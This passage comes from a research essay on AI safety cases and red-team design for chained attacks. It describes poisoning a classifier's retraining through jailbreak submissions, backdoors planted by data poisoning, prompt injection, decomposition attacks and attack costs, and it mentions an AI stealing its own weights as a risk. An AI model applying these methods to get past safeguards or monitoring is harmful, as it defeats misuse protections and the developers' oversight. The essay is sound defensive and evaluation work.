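| The model behaves in tests as it does in use (C2.2.1.5) | Nobody who might poison it plausibly wants to help novices | Weaker, because anyone who can submit a jailbreak might poison it |
| The estimated time cost of bans is conservative (C2.2.2) | The separate test of bans | Fails, because the novice triggers few bans |
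| The estimate of current risk is conservative (C2.2.3) | Expert judgment | Fails, because E(r) is too high |
| The forecast covers a sudden loss of all safeguards (C2.2.4) | The simulation | Holds |
| The safeguards will stay in place (C3) | No outsider seems both motivated and able to remove them | Fails if the poisoner is motivated, since Huang's team showed a way to do it |

The bans fail too, because they respond to requests that the classifiers mark as suspicious. This is easy to miss because the separate test measures how much time an attacker loses to each ban, which the poisoning doesn't change. In the invented example, suppose 60 of the 90 days came from 20 bans of three days each. A novice whose requests the classifier passes gets no bans and also spends much less time looking for a jailbreak. If E(120) falls to 10 days and 35% of attempts last the necessary 70 days, the expected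 number of successes rises to 1.75 a year. The uplift is then 1.65, eleven times the developer's estimate.

The safety case rules out data poisoning based on the poisoner's likely motives. This argument is more convincing when poisoning requires rare access to training data than when anyone can submit a jailbreak. A poisoner also doesn't have to share the novice's aims and might just want to sell the method. The case partly addresses this because its developer buys jailbreaks on black markets when they become cheap enough for novices. But the developer won't find a method that the poisoner gives privately to one person.

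The worst-case forecast still holds because it already assumes that every safeguard has failed and that the assistant is as useful as an unprotected one. Results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that this assumption is only slightly pessimistic. Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ) reduced the capabilities of three protected Claude models by less than 5%. The closest competing attack got 84% of harmful prompts past the classifier on two of those models and reduced their capabilities by 10% to 14%.

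But a forecast helps only if the developer acts in time. If the risk will cross the threshold in three months and the problem takes one month to fix, the developer has about two months to notice it. People may soon notice a universal jailbreak posted online. But a poisoned classifier still blocks jailbreaks that don't mention the concept, so the red team might test it every day without finding anything wrong.

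The case therefore needs another claim, that retraining cannot weaken a classifier without the developer noticing. The developer could support this claim by keeping an older, trusted classifier running on live traffic and investigating requests that it flags but the new one passes. This should work for plainly harmful requests, but less well for new kinds of jailbreak, which the old classifier never learned to recognize. An attacker could combine such a jailbreak with the concept and get past both classifiers.

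### What a novice can afford

The published attacks cost little compared with $30,000. The table assumes, for illustration, that the H100 chips McKenzie and colleagues used rent for $5 an hour. Their full attack would use up the budget only if the price reached about $59 an hour.

| Attack | What it used | Cost | Share of $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPJ against Anthropic's classifiers | 660,000 queries | $330 | 1.1% |
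| BPJ against GPT-5's prompt classifier | 800,000 queries | $210 | 0.7% |
| STACK, full version | 507 chip-hours | $2,535 | 8.5% |
| STACK, developed on a stand-in pipeline | 15 chip-hours | $75 | 0.3% |

These figures leave out most of what a novice would find difficult, including the months of research behind BPJ. Davies and colleagues note that Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop less skilled people, who may have fewer queries and less time and would struggle to implement the attack. For a novice, hiring an engineer for three months at $10,000 a month would use up the whole budget.

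Davies' team was exempt from bans, and access could cost even more for an attacker who isn't. Suppose half of an ordinary attacker's queries trigger a flag, the company bans an account after 100 flags, and a new account with a verified identity costs $20. The attacker would need 3,300 accounts, costing $66,000. With these invented numbers, the ban policy raises the price of the attack from $330 to more than twice the novice's budget.

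Looking for a jailbreak by hand is also expensive. At $50 an hour, the 3,700 hours of public testing that produced one universal jailbreak against Anthropic's classifiers would cost $185,000. But a skilled attacker could find one for far less, since the test lasted only seven days and four participants got harmful answers to the eight target questions.

No one has published an estimate of what it would take to produce the poisoned submissions. Huang's team needed only 18, but each had to be a working jailbreak. Producing those would be much harder against a strong classifier than against the open one they used, although the attacker's task would be easier if the developer also collected weaker jailbreaks from public forums.

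All these figures describe the cost of developing an attack. Once a universal jailbreak exists, an unskilled person can use it by copying text. A safety case should therefore estimate what a novice would pay for a finished attack. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by letting the red team search the internet and buy jailbreaks with a novice's budget.

Many novices may not need to chain attacks, or even use a jailbreak. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking questions easily got around existing defenses. It also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a leading misuse dataset without refusing. Those models are old, but the result shows that a safety case can fail because of its test questions even if no one chains attacks.

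### Assuming chains by default

The best argument for assuming chained attacks is that attackers choose their own route. If a developer leaves a workable route out of the safety case, it will underestimate the risk. The lack of recorded chains is weak reassurance, since investigators could easily miss them.

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, comes close to this position. It argues that real attacks often have several stages and recommends describing them as chains that run from entry to consequence. In one example, an attacker poisons a model, and a visual trigger later causes it to make a robot do something harmful. However, the survey recommends this as a way to classify attacks and doesn't say that safety cases must assume chained attacks.

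Records of real attackers only partly support the survey. Many attacks had several steps, but in none did the attacker clearly use one class of attack to disable an AI safeguard built against another.

Testing every chain is also impractical. Five entry points give 20 ordered pairs and 60 ordered sequences of three, and each covers many attacks and defenses. A developer could instead assume that the first step always works. This sets q to 1 in the earlier formula for overall risk, (1 − q)a + qb, so the risk becomes b. For defenses that depend on a corrupted model or classifier, b may be close to 100%.

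Some systems could still pass, so the common objection that none would is too strong. The email company could use ordinary code to block messages to unapproved addresses, which would limit the damage even if an attacker controlled the model. A chatbot that can explain how to make a weapon is harder to protect this way, because the answer itself is harmful. Its developer could restrict access to vetted users or remove the knowledge from the model. Assuming by default that chained attacks succeed would still rule out releasing some models to the public.

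### Covering only a stated attacker

A developer could include in a safety case only the chains that a particular attacker could carry out. Clymer and colleagues build their case around a specified attacker, though they don't discuss which chains a novice could manage. They warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no benefit. Working on unlikely chains also leaves developers less time to defend against the simple jailbreaks that attackers already use.

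This approach fits the records of real attackers, who mostly relied on false claims of permission and other simple methods. It also fits what red teams can measure. McKenzie and colleagues think that human red-teaming may be a good guide to attacks of low or medium sophistication, but that a time-limited test could greatly overestimate a system's security.

The result depends on how the developer describes the attacker, which is the weakness of this approach. For preventing model theft, the EU's code of practice describes one attacker as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Such a team could afford every attack in the cost table and could probably do the engineering too, so a system that passes against the novice could fail against them.

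A description of a lone attacker also leaves out cooperation. In the poisoned-submission example, one person has the skill and another, a novice, wants to cause harm, but the safety case covers only the novice. Its limit on the novice's means should account for help the novice could buy or get for free. The description also needs regular updates, because AI agents may soon do work that a novice would now have to pay an engineer to do.

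### Looking for chains where defenses are connected

A narrower rule would require analyzing chained attacks only where defenses share data, models or controls. As with common-cause failures, testing two defenses separately can be misleading if something connects them, but should be sound otherwise.

*MCP-in-SoS* (2026) offers some evidence that systems with one weakness often have another in a shared layer. It examined open-source servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Of the projects with weaknesses in their tools, 87% also had weaknesses in the protocol layer, which includes access control, as did 88% of those with weaknesses in their data resources. The paper suggests that weak access control lets attackers reach the other flaws.

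That explanation is plausible, but the percentages alone don't establish it. If 85% of all the projects had protocol weaknesses, 87% would be close to what you'd expect by chance. These are also ordinary software flaws, and finding two of them in the same project doesn't show that an attacker can combine them.

The cross-class chains described earlier are a better test of the rule.

| Chain | What connects the defenses | Does the rule find it? |
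|---|---|---|
| Poisoned instruction data, then prompt injection | Injection training starts from the poisoned model | Yes |
| Poisoned submissions, then a jailbreak | The classifier's training data includes text derived from attackers' submissions | Yes |
| Prompt injection, then changed approval settings | The agent can edit the control | Yes |
| Malicious fine-tuning, then coded prompts | The classifier has to understand what the model writes | Probably not |

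The rule misses the last chain because the classifier can be a separate model with its own training data and controls. A better rule would be to identify what each defense relies on and check whether someone at another entry point could change it. This would find all four chains, but that is weak evidence for the rule because it was written with those chains in mind.

In the example case, applying the better rule would reveal two problems before anyone ran an attack. The classifiers depend on outsiders' submissions being safe to learn from, and the bans depend on the classifiers flagging suspicious requests. A careful reading of the design is enough to find these dependencies, and it takes far less work than testing 20 pairs of attack classes.

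The rule finds chains that are possible in principle, but judging which ones matter still requires a description of the attacker. Of the three approaches, checking dependencies seems the best place to start. A developer can then test the chains that the stated attacker could carry out, alone or with outside help. For the rest, the developer can name the dependency in the safety case and explain why it thinks nobody will exploit it, as Clymer and colleagues did with data poisoning. Readers can then disagree with a specific claim.

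### What officials and developers ask for

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must achieve, then describe the safeguards, collect evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and finally decide whether all of this is enough. The evidence can come from red-teaming all the safeguards together or from testing individual components. AISI also sees value in naming the attackers and assumptions.

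AISI's summary doesn't mention attacks that combine classes, but it distinguishes safeguards within the system from "maintenance safeguards", which keep the others effective over time. Daily retraining is a maintenance safeguard, and it is also how the attacker reaches the classifier in the poisoned-submission chain. A developer who tested only the classifier could follow much of the summary's advice and still miss the chain.

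The EU's code of practice goes further in some ways. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules were due to begin on August 2, 2026.

The code's safety chapter, which the nonprofit reproduces as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers the most advanced general-purpose models. Several of its requirements are relevant to chains:

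- Safeguards must be robust enough under attack, with fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking as examples.
- Evaluations must consider whether anyone has "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" a safeguard, or could do so in future.
- The developer must leave a safety margin that allows for such failures.
- The developer must report the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for release would no longer hold.

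The chapter doesn't explicitly mention combined attacks, but a developer could hardly meet the last requirement honestly while leaving out a known chain of attacks. If the case for release assumes that nobody can poison the classifier's retraining, then successful poisoning is one of those conditions.

The code's treatment of poisoned data has a gap. It lists checking training data for tampering among its measures against insiders, such as dishonest employees, but the person who submits a poisoned jailbreak is an outsider using a channel the developer opened on purpose. The code also mentions reviewing training data for poisoning, but only as an example of how to gather information about risks.

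Google DeepMind has described a method that could easily include chained attacks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) recommends writing a detailed argument that the safeguards are sufficient, identifying its key assumptions, and trying to break them. It also recommends giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker might put in more effort than the red team. The assumption that retraining only strengthens a classifier would be a natural one to test.

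Shah and colleagues say future work should consider safeguards for combinations of broader risks, such as an AI system that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights, but they don't discuss combining attack classes in this part of their approach. They also acknowledge that researchers need better ways to relate red-team results to overall risk, which the uplift model attempts to do.

Industry guidance is also cautious about combinations of defenses. The Frontier Model Forum is an association of leading AI companies, and its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) makes no claim about the ideal combination of safeguards because researchers are still working out how to measure their resilience to new attacks. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work.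 It reports that current evaluations focus on model-level safeguards and not the whole set, which also includes access controls and monitoring after release. An evaluation that leaves out monitoring can't show whether a corrupted classifier would also stop the bans. GovAI proposes combining results into safeguard levels for different kinds of attacker.

Without an agreed standard, decisions about particular models have depended on less formal judgments. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how US officials informally raised concerns with Anthropic that people could get around the safeguards on Claude Fable. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. If the company judges improvement by how many known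 jailbreaks the filters block, a poisoned filter could pass, because it still blocks those well.

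## How to organize red teams to find chains

Suppose the email company hires three red teams. One tries to poison the assistant's training data, one writes emails with hidden instructions, and one tries to get the assistant to help with crimes. Each team receives a copy of the assistant in which every defense outside its specialty works as intended. Even if all three teams do excellent work, the company won't know whether poisoned data weakens the assistant's training against prompt injection.

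There are practical reasons to divide the work this way. Testers can try a jailbreak in minutes, but a poisoning attack needs a training run before they can tell whether it worked. The testers also come from different fields. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cybersecurity red teams. None of the cybersecurity papers mentioned a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported a team exploiting the ordinary software around a model. Automated tools have a similar gap. According to *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026), they focus mainly on jailbreaks or on planting backdoors during training.

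### What each arrangement would find or miss

| Arrangement | Likely to find | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| One team per attack class | Stronger attacks within each class | Chains, because each team starts with the other defenses intact |
| One team per product | Chains between a product's parts, such as an agent that can edit its own settings | Weaknesses in datasets or models that several products share |
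| One mixed team | Chains that need several kinds of expertise | Attacks that need deep specialization or more time than the test allows |
| Relay teams, each starting from another's success | Chains with a slow first step | Chains whose first step looks worthless, so nobody passes it on |

The table is based on reasoning about how chains work. No one seems to have compared the four arrangements on the same system. Sinha and colleagues argue for merging AI and cybersecurity teams because attackers take the easiest route through a system, whichever field it belongs to. They acknowledge that others want separate bug bounties and disclosure centers for AI, partly for fear that cybersecurity's habits would not suit a young field.

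The best case for a mixed team comes from a test of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and uses a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the test, which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran with specialists in cybersecurity and in AI agents. The team found two ordinary software flaws and at first thought them useless to an attacker because the product's other protections blocked their use. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent. The full chain worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

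Software specialists alone might have dismissed the two flaws, and prompt injection specialists might never have found them. Still, this is a single success, and no other kind of team tested the same version for comparison.

Microsoft's red team also works across fields. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on more than 80 operations in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. They advise starting from the harm an attacker could cause and working backward to the possible routes, so the team chooses the attack class last. In one operation, the team used prompt injections to learn about an application's internal functions and then to produce code that leaked private data through them. A team that tested only the model would have missed this route, which ran from the model into the software around it. Their advice is practitioners' judgment, though it rests on an unusually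 wide range of products.

Relay teams should help most when the first step is slow. In a hypothetical example, each attempt to plant a backdoor by poisoning takes a week and works 10% of the time, and each attempt to exploit a working backdoor takes a day and works half the time. A team that returns to a clean model after every failed exploit will spend an average of 20 weeks on poisoning before a whole chain succeeds. A relay team will average 10 weeks because it keeps the first working backdoor. If the company plants the backdoor itself, with full control of the data, one training run may be enough.

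### Giving each assumption to someone

Shah and colleagues recommend trying to break each assumption behind a safety argument. This method suits chains because it divides the work by assumption and lets red teamers use any kind of attack. Someone assigned to disprove "retraining only strengthens the classifier" can use a poisoned submission, a software flaw or anything else that works. If the assumption fails, the developer has to decide whether the argument still holds without it or the safeguards need more work.

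A system with loosened safeguards, one of the extra advantages that Shah and colleagues would give red teams, is a poor imitation of a corrupted defense. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1 and blocks those above 0.5. Raising the cutoff to 0.7 lets more borderline requests through. A poisoned classifier might instead give 0.1 to a blatantly harmful request that mentions the attacker's chosen concept and score everything else correctly. Testers who had only the looser cutoff would learn nothing about that weakness.

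The appendix on red teams by Clymer and colleagues deals mostly with how to recruit and pay testers. The developer hires contractors for their skill at evading safeguards and finds a wider range of people through a bug bounty. Contractors earn a wage plus a bonus for raising the estimated risk and own no shares in the company. To keep them motivated, the developer drops those who do much worse than the rest. Testers can word requests however they like and attempt them in any order.

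These rules make sense for jailbreaks, but they could discourage chains. A contractor who spends six weeks corrupting the retraining data has no answered requests to report and looks like a poor performer. One remedy would be to pay a bonus for breaking a listed assumption, even if nobody has yet used the break to get a harmful answer.

Another of their appendices describes a test, close to a relay, of how well daily retraining copes with new jailbreaks. The developer takes a jailbreak that worked, makes several edited versions, and gives each to a different tester to continue from. A developer could hand out copies of a corrupted classifier in the same way. All of this advice, like Shah and colleagues', comes from reasoning about good tests, and neither team compared its proposals with an alternative.

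### Starting with one defense already corrupted

Security teams often run "assumed breach" tests, which begin with the attacker already past one defense. To test for chains, they would start with one defense already corrupted. This measures b, the attack success rate after corruption. They would need a separate test to measure q, the chance that an outsider could cause the corruption.

The closest published example is the UK AI Security Institute's work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, which began in May 2025. OpenAI gave the testers models with some guardrails removed, showed them its safety monitors' reasoning, switched off account bans and disabled selected safeguards so the testers could probe individual parts. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Tests of the whole product were especially useful and exposed configuration errors that let harmful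 material in or out without triggering moderation. Toward the end, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off many flags while the testers developed it.

VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers with relevant PhDs also made 110 attack attempts on ChatGPT Agent, and 16 of the attempts exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds. The two groups differed in skills, time and methods, so we can't tell from these figures how much the extra access helped.

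A corrupted safeguard is also harder to notice than one that is switched off. A corrupted classifier, for example, still handles most requests normally, so an assumed-breach test should use a corrupted copy where possible. If the staff who monitor the system don't know which copy is running, the test also shows whether they would notice the corruption.

### A worked example with three defenses

Suppose the email company has trained its assistant to ignore injected instructions and placed a classifier in front of it to block harmful requests. Every night, a pipeline collects reported jailbreaks and retrains the classifier on variants of them. To save money, the company uses the assistant's model to write the variants.

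| Defense | What it relies on | Who tries to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Injection training | The model's earlier training data was clean | Data specialists |
| Retraining pipeline | The model ignores instructions inside submitted jailbreaks | Injection specialists |
| Classifier | The labels on its training samples are right | Classifier specialists |

The red team could then proceed as follows, with invented results:

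1. **Test each part alone.** The injection specialists hide instructions in 200 submitted jailbreaks, and the model follows 2 of them. Other testers send 500 harmful requests, and the classifier misses 25, or 5%.
2. **Corrupt the model.** The data specialists train a copy on poisoned data, then apply the usual injection training. When a submission contains the trigger, the copy follows 180 of 200 hidden instructions.
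3. **Corrupt the classifier separately.** Without waiting for the model, the classifier specialists put mislabeled samples directly into a copy of the training set. The retrained classifier misses 300 of 500 harmful requests that mention a chosen concept. A classifier retrained on clean data misses 30 of the same 500.
4. **Join the steps.** The team replaces the handmade samples with variants that the backdoored model wrote. The classifier now misses 225 of the 500.
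5. **Test the whole system.** With the assistant's own refusals and the account bans switched back on, 40 of the 500 requests get harmful answers, compared with 4 on a clean system.
6. **Try to make the first breach real.** The data specialists find out whether an outsider could get poisoned samples into the model's training data.

Teams divided by attack class would probably have stopped after the first step and reported a 1% failure rate for injections and 5% for harmful requests. The later steps show that the chain raises the share of harmful answers from 0.8% to 8%. The comparisons with the clean system matter because the concept alone might help a request get past the classifier. The team should also try its strongest ordinary attack on the clean system, since a combination of attacks can do worse than the best of them alone.

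The corrupted copies also save time because they let the second and third steps run in parallel. If the mislabeled samples had done no harm, the company could have skipped the rest. Some poisoning tests are fast. A red team that retrained classifiers as quickly as Anthropic does could test many poisoned training sets in a day.

The company might respond by having a different model, trained on other data, write the variants. That would break the link between the backdoor and the classifier. The classifier would still be vulnerable to mislabeled samples from any other source, so the third finding should stay open.

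### Shared records and a common vocabulary

CAISI's two software flaws looked useless until someone found an attack that could use them. A company that records only complete attacks would have discarded them. A more useful record would list what each partial success requires, what it changes, how long the change lasts and which defense it weakens. Forty findings make 1,560 ordered pairs, far too many to test, but a team could start with the pairs in which one attack makes a change that the other requires.

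Experiments with automated attackers provide some support for building on earlier attempts. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) found that, with the same number of queries to a defended model, an attacking model succeeded more often when it could revise its earlier attempts than when it made independent ones. The gap widened as the number of queries grew. The comparison involved one model working alone, so it supports the idea for teams only by analogy.

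Red teams can share records more easily if they use the same terms. Bullwinkel and colleagues label their attacks, where possible, with two public catalogs from MITRE, a US research organization. ATT&CK covers attacks on ordinary computer systems, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI. They filed a jailbreak of an image-reading model under ATLAS and a flaw in a video-processing program under ATT&CK, so a team using both catalogs can record both halves of a cross-class chain. The next team can't find a chain from these labels alone, though, because a technique's name doesn't describe the state of the system after the attack. Microsoft's scheme also has separate entries for the weakness and the impact.

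Records also protect against staff turnover. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work, and more than half had been doing it for less than a year. They also cite earlier research in which company reorganizations destroyed the institutional memory of people working on responsible AI. A relay that lasts months is particularly vulnerable to turnover, because the person who planted a backdoor may have left before anyone tries to use it.

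### Retesting after each update

An update can repair one defense and weaken another, so red teams should keep and rerun old attacks, including those that failed. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends automated test suites for this, along with a written record of each attacker's access and criteria for success. Bullwinkel and colleagues favor repeated rounds of attack and repair, partly because a repair can introduce new risks. Neither recommendation comes with a test of how often retesting catches a chain.

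Wallace and colleagues' results show that old attacks can make a model look more secure than it is. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against attacks from GPT-Red, an automated red-teaming model, and then reran a set of injections that people had written for a 2025 competition. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. On attacks and scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of training, including some it chose for their strength, the model's resistance rates were above 50% but no higher than 89%.

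Old attacks are an even weaker test for the poisoned classifier in the worked example, because it still blocks them. After each change to the model that writes the variants, the company would also have to rerun the corruption step by feeding fresh poisoned submissions to a copy of the pipeline.

### When a thousand attacks are the same attack

A red team can collect many successful attacks and learn very little. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two published programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, that learn to write prompt injections by trial and error. Both attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and produced 4,282.

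The team retrained the model on each collection and attacked the retrained models with three methods not used in training. They repeated the comparison with a second model and a second way of training. The table shows how many of 40 test tasks the best of the three methods hijacked. The last column is for the team's own attack program.

| Model and type of training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | On PISmith's | On PIPETTE's |
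|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards for good behavior | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying correct behavior | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewards for good behavior | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying correct behavior | 6 | 8 | 2 |

In three of four cases, training agents on PISmith's larger collection of attacks gave a weaker defense than training them on the smaller one. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, described this in November as agents becoming easier to hijack after training on more attacks, but the comparison is with agents trained on the smaller collection, not untrained ones. Only one gap is large, and the other three amount to one or two tasks. Zorz also notes that the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected model.

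He and colleagues think the programs found a few tricks that worked and kept rewording them. Both programs include rewards or adjustments meant to encourage variety, but these look at wording, and RL-Hammer's designers found that it could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PIPETTE tries to reward new tricks instead. A language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, and the program builds a list of the basic strategies in those descriptions. A new attack then earns an extra reward of

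r = s(1 − e)

where s is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and e, between 0 and 1, measures how well the strategies already on the list explain it. A reworded old trick with e = 0.9 earns 0.1, while a new one with e = 0.2 earns 0.8. The program regularly updates the list, so a new trick stops earning much once it becomes familiar.

PIPETTE's collection gave the strongest defense in all four cases and was the largest of the three for both models, so size did no harm by itself. The explanation is plausible but not certain, because the collections also differed in size and sampling, and the measure of novelty depends on a language model's judgment.

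*AutoPI* (2026), which presents an automated search for injections, also reports variety of technique as a result, whereas most earlier programs aimed for success and few queries. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking the spread of attacks alongside their success rate. A company can also get variety by involving more people. NIST, which includes CAISI, considers public competitions a unique way to find out how well systems withstand attack.

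These attacks on agents all belong to one class, and *PIPETTE*'s threat model assumes that nobody has changed the model's weights. A red team that counts successes has the same problem on a larger scale, because it has no reason to leave the class in which it first succeeded. It could borrow *PIPETTE*'s rule and value each finding by whether it breaks an assumption that nobody has broken before.

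### Automated searches that combine attacks

Several programs already combine attacks automatically. *Stop Fixating on Prompts* (2026) describes AutoRedTeamer, a 2025 system in which one AI agent collects new attacks from research papers and another uses a memory of earlier strategies to combine them. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) sets a high success rate and variety in meaning as the goals for such searches.

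A search that only sends prompts can't find a chain that begins in training. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* describes a separate program, AutoBackdoor, that covers the training stage. In it, an agent writes triggers and poisoned samples without human help, and the resulting backdoors are harder to remove than handmade ones. A red team could connect a program like this to a prompt search, though the training runs would make each round slow and expensive.

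GPT-Red is the largest effort so far. OpenAI trained it with about as much computing power as it used for the same stage of training its recent GPT-5 models. In scenarios from the 2025 competition, GPT-Red found working injections in far more cases than the human participants. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

Their preliminary experiments also suggest that training against varied defenders helps keep such a search from repeating itself. An attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow set of tricks. When it trained against many defenders with different strengths, it learned to look for each one's weaknesses. Attacks that beat one of nine models often failed on others. This evidence is informal, but it agrees with the results from *PIPETTE*.

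GPT-Red covers both injections and jailbreaks, but it doesn't search for cross-class chains that start with poisoned data. Its threat model lets the attacker change a single tool response or a few unprotected files, but not the defenders' training data. A developer could extend the method by adding deliberately corrupted models to the group of defenders. For a backdoor, the developer would need to supply the trigger, because the search could hardly guess an arbitrary phrase. The search could then look for the most damaging use of the backdoor, a task at which it has the advantage over a person.

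### Access, secrecy and publication

Most of these tests need access that companies rarely give. The UK institute's work depended on custom configurations that OpenAI built for it, and the two teams met about once a week. Testing for poisoned data would also require permission to alter copies of the training set. An employee could mistakenly deploy one of the backdoored models trained on that data, so the company would have to label and isolate them, then delete them after testing.

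Full knowledge of the safeguards makes a red team more effective, but every person who has it could leak it. A company could tell each tester about only one defense, but then no tester would see how the defenses interact. The best compromise is probably a small group that knows the whole design and assigns the tests.

Companies also have reasons to keep the results private. Ren and colleagues note that disclosure can damage a company's reputation. But withholding results about a chain can leave other organizations exposed, because the weaknesses may be spread across several of them. In the email company's case, these could include the host of a public dataset, the laboratory that trained the model and the company itself. None of them can fix the whole chain, and each may think another is responsible.

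Publishing a working chain is risky because the company may repair only one of its weaknesses. A chain fails if any step fails, so repairing the easiest weakness is enough to stop the published attack. Readers can then look for new ways to connect the remaining weaknesses, much as SearchLeak followed EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

OpenAI's account of the CAISI test is a reasonable model for publication because it gives the types of weakness, the success rate and the time to a fix, but not the attack steps. Sinha and colleagues write that some AI weaknesses have no known fix. They recommend treating each as a general class, recording particular attacks separately, and allowing more time and involving more organizations before disclosure. Open models need the most care, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep using the vulnerable version after the developer releases a better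 one.
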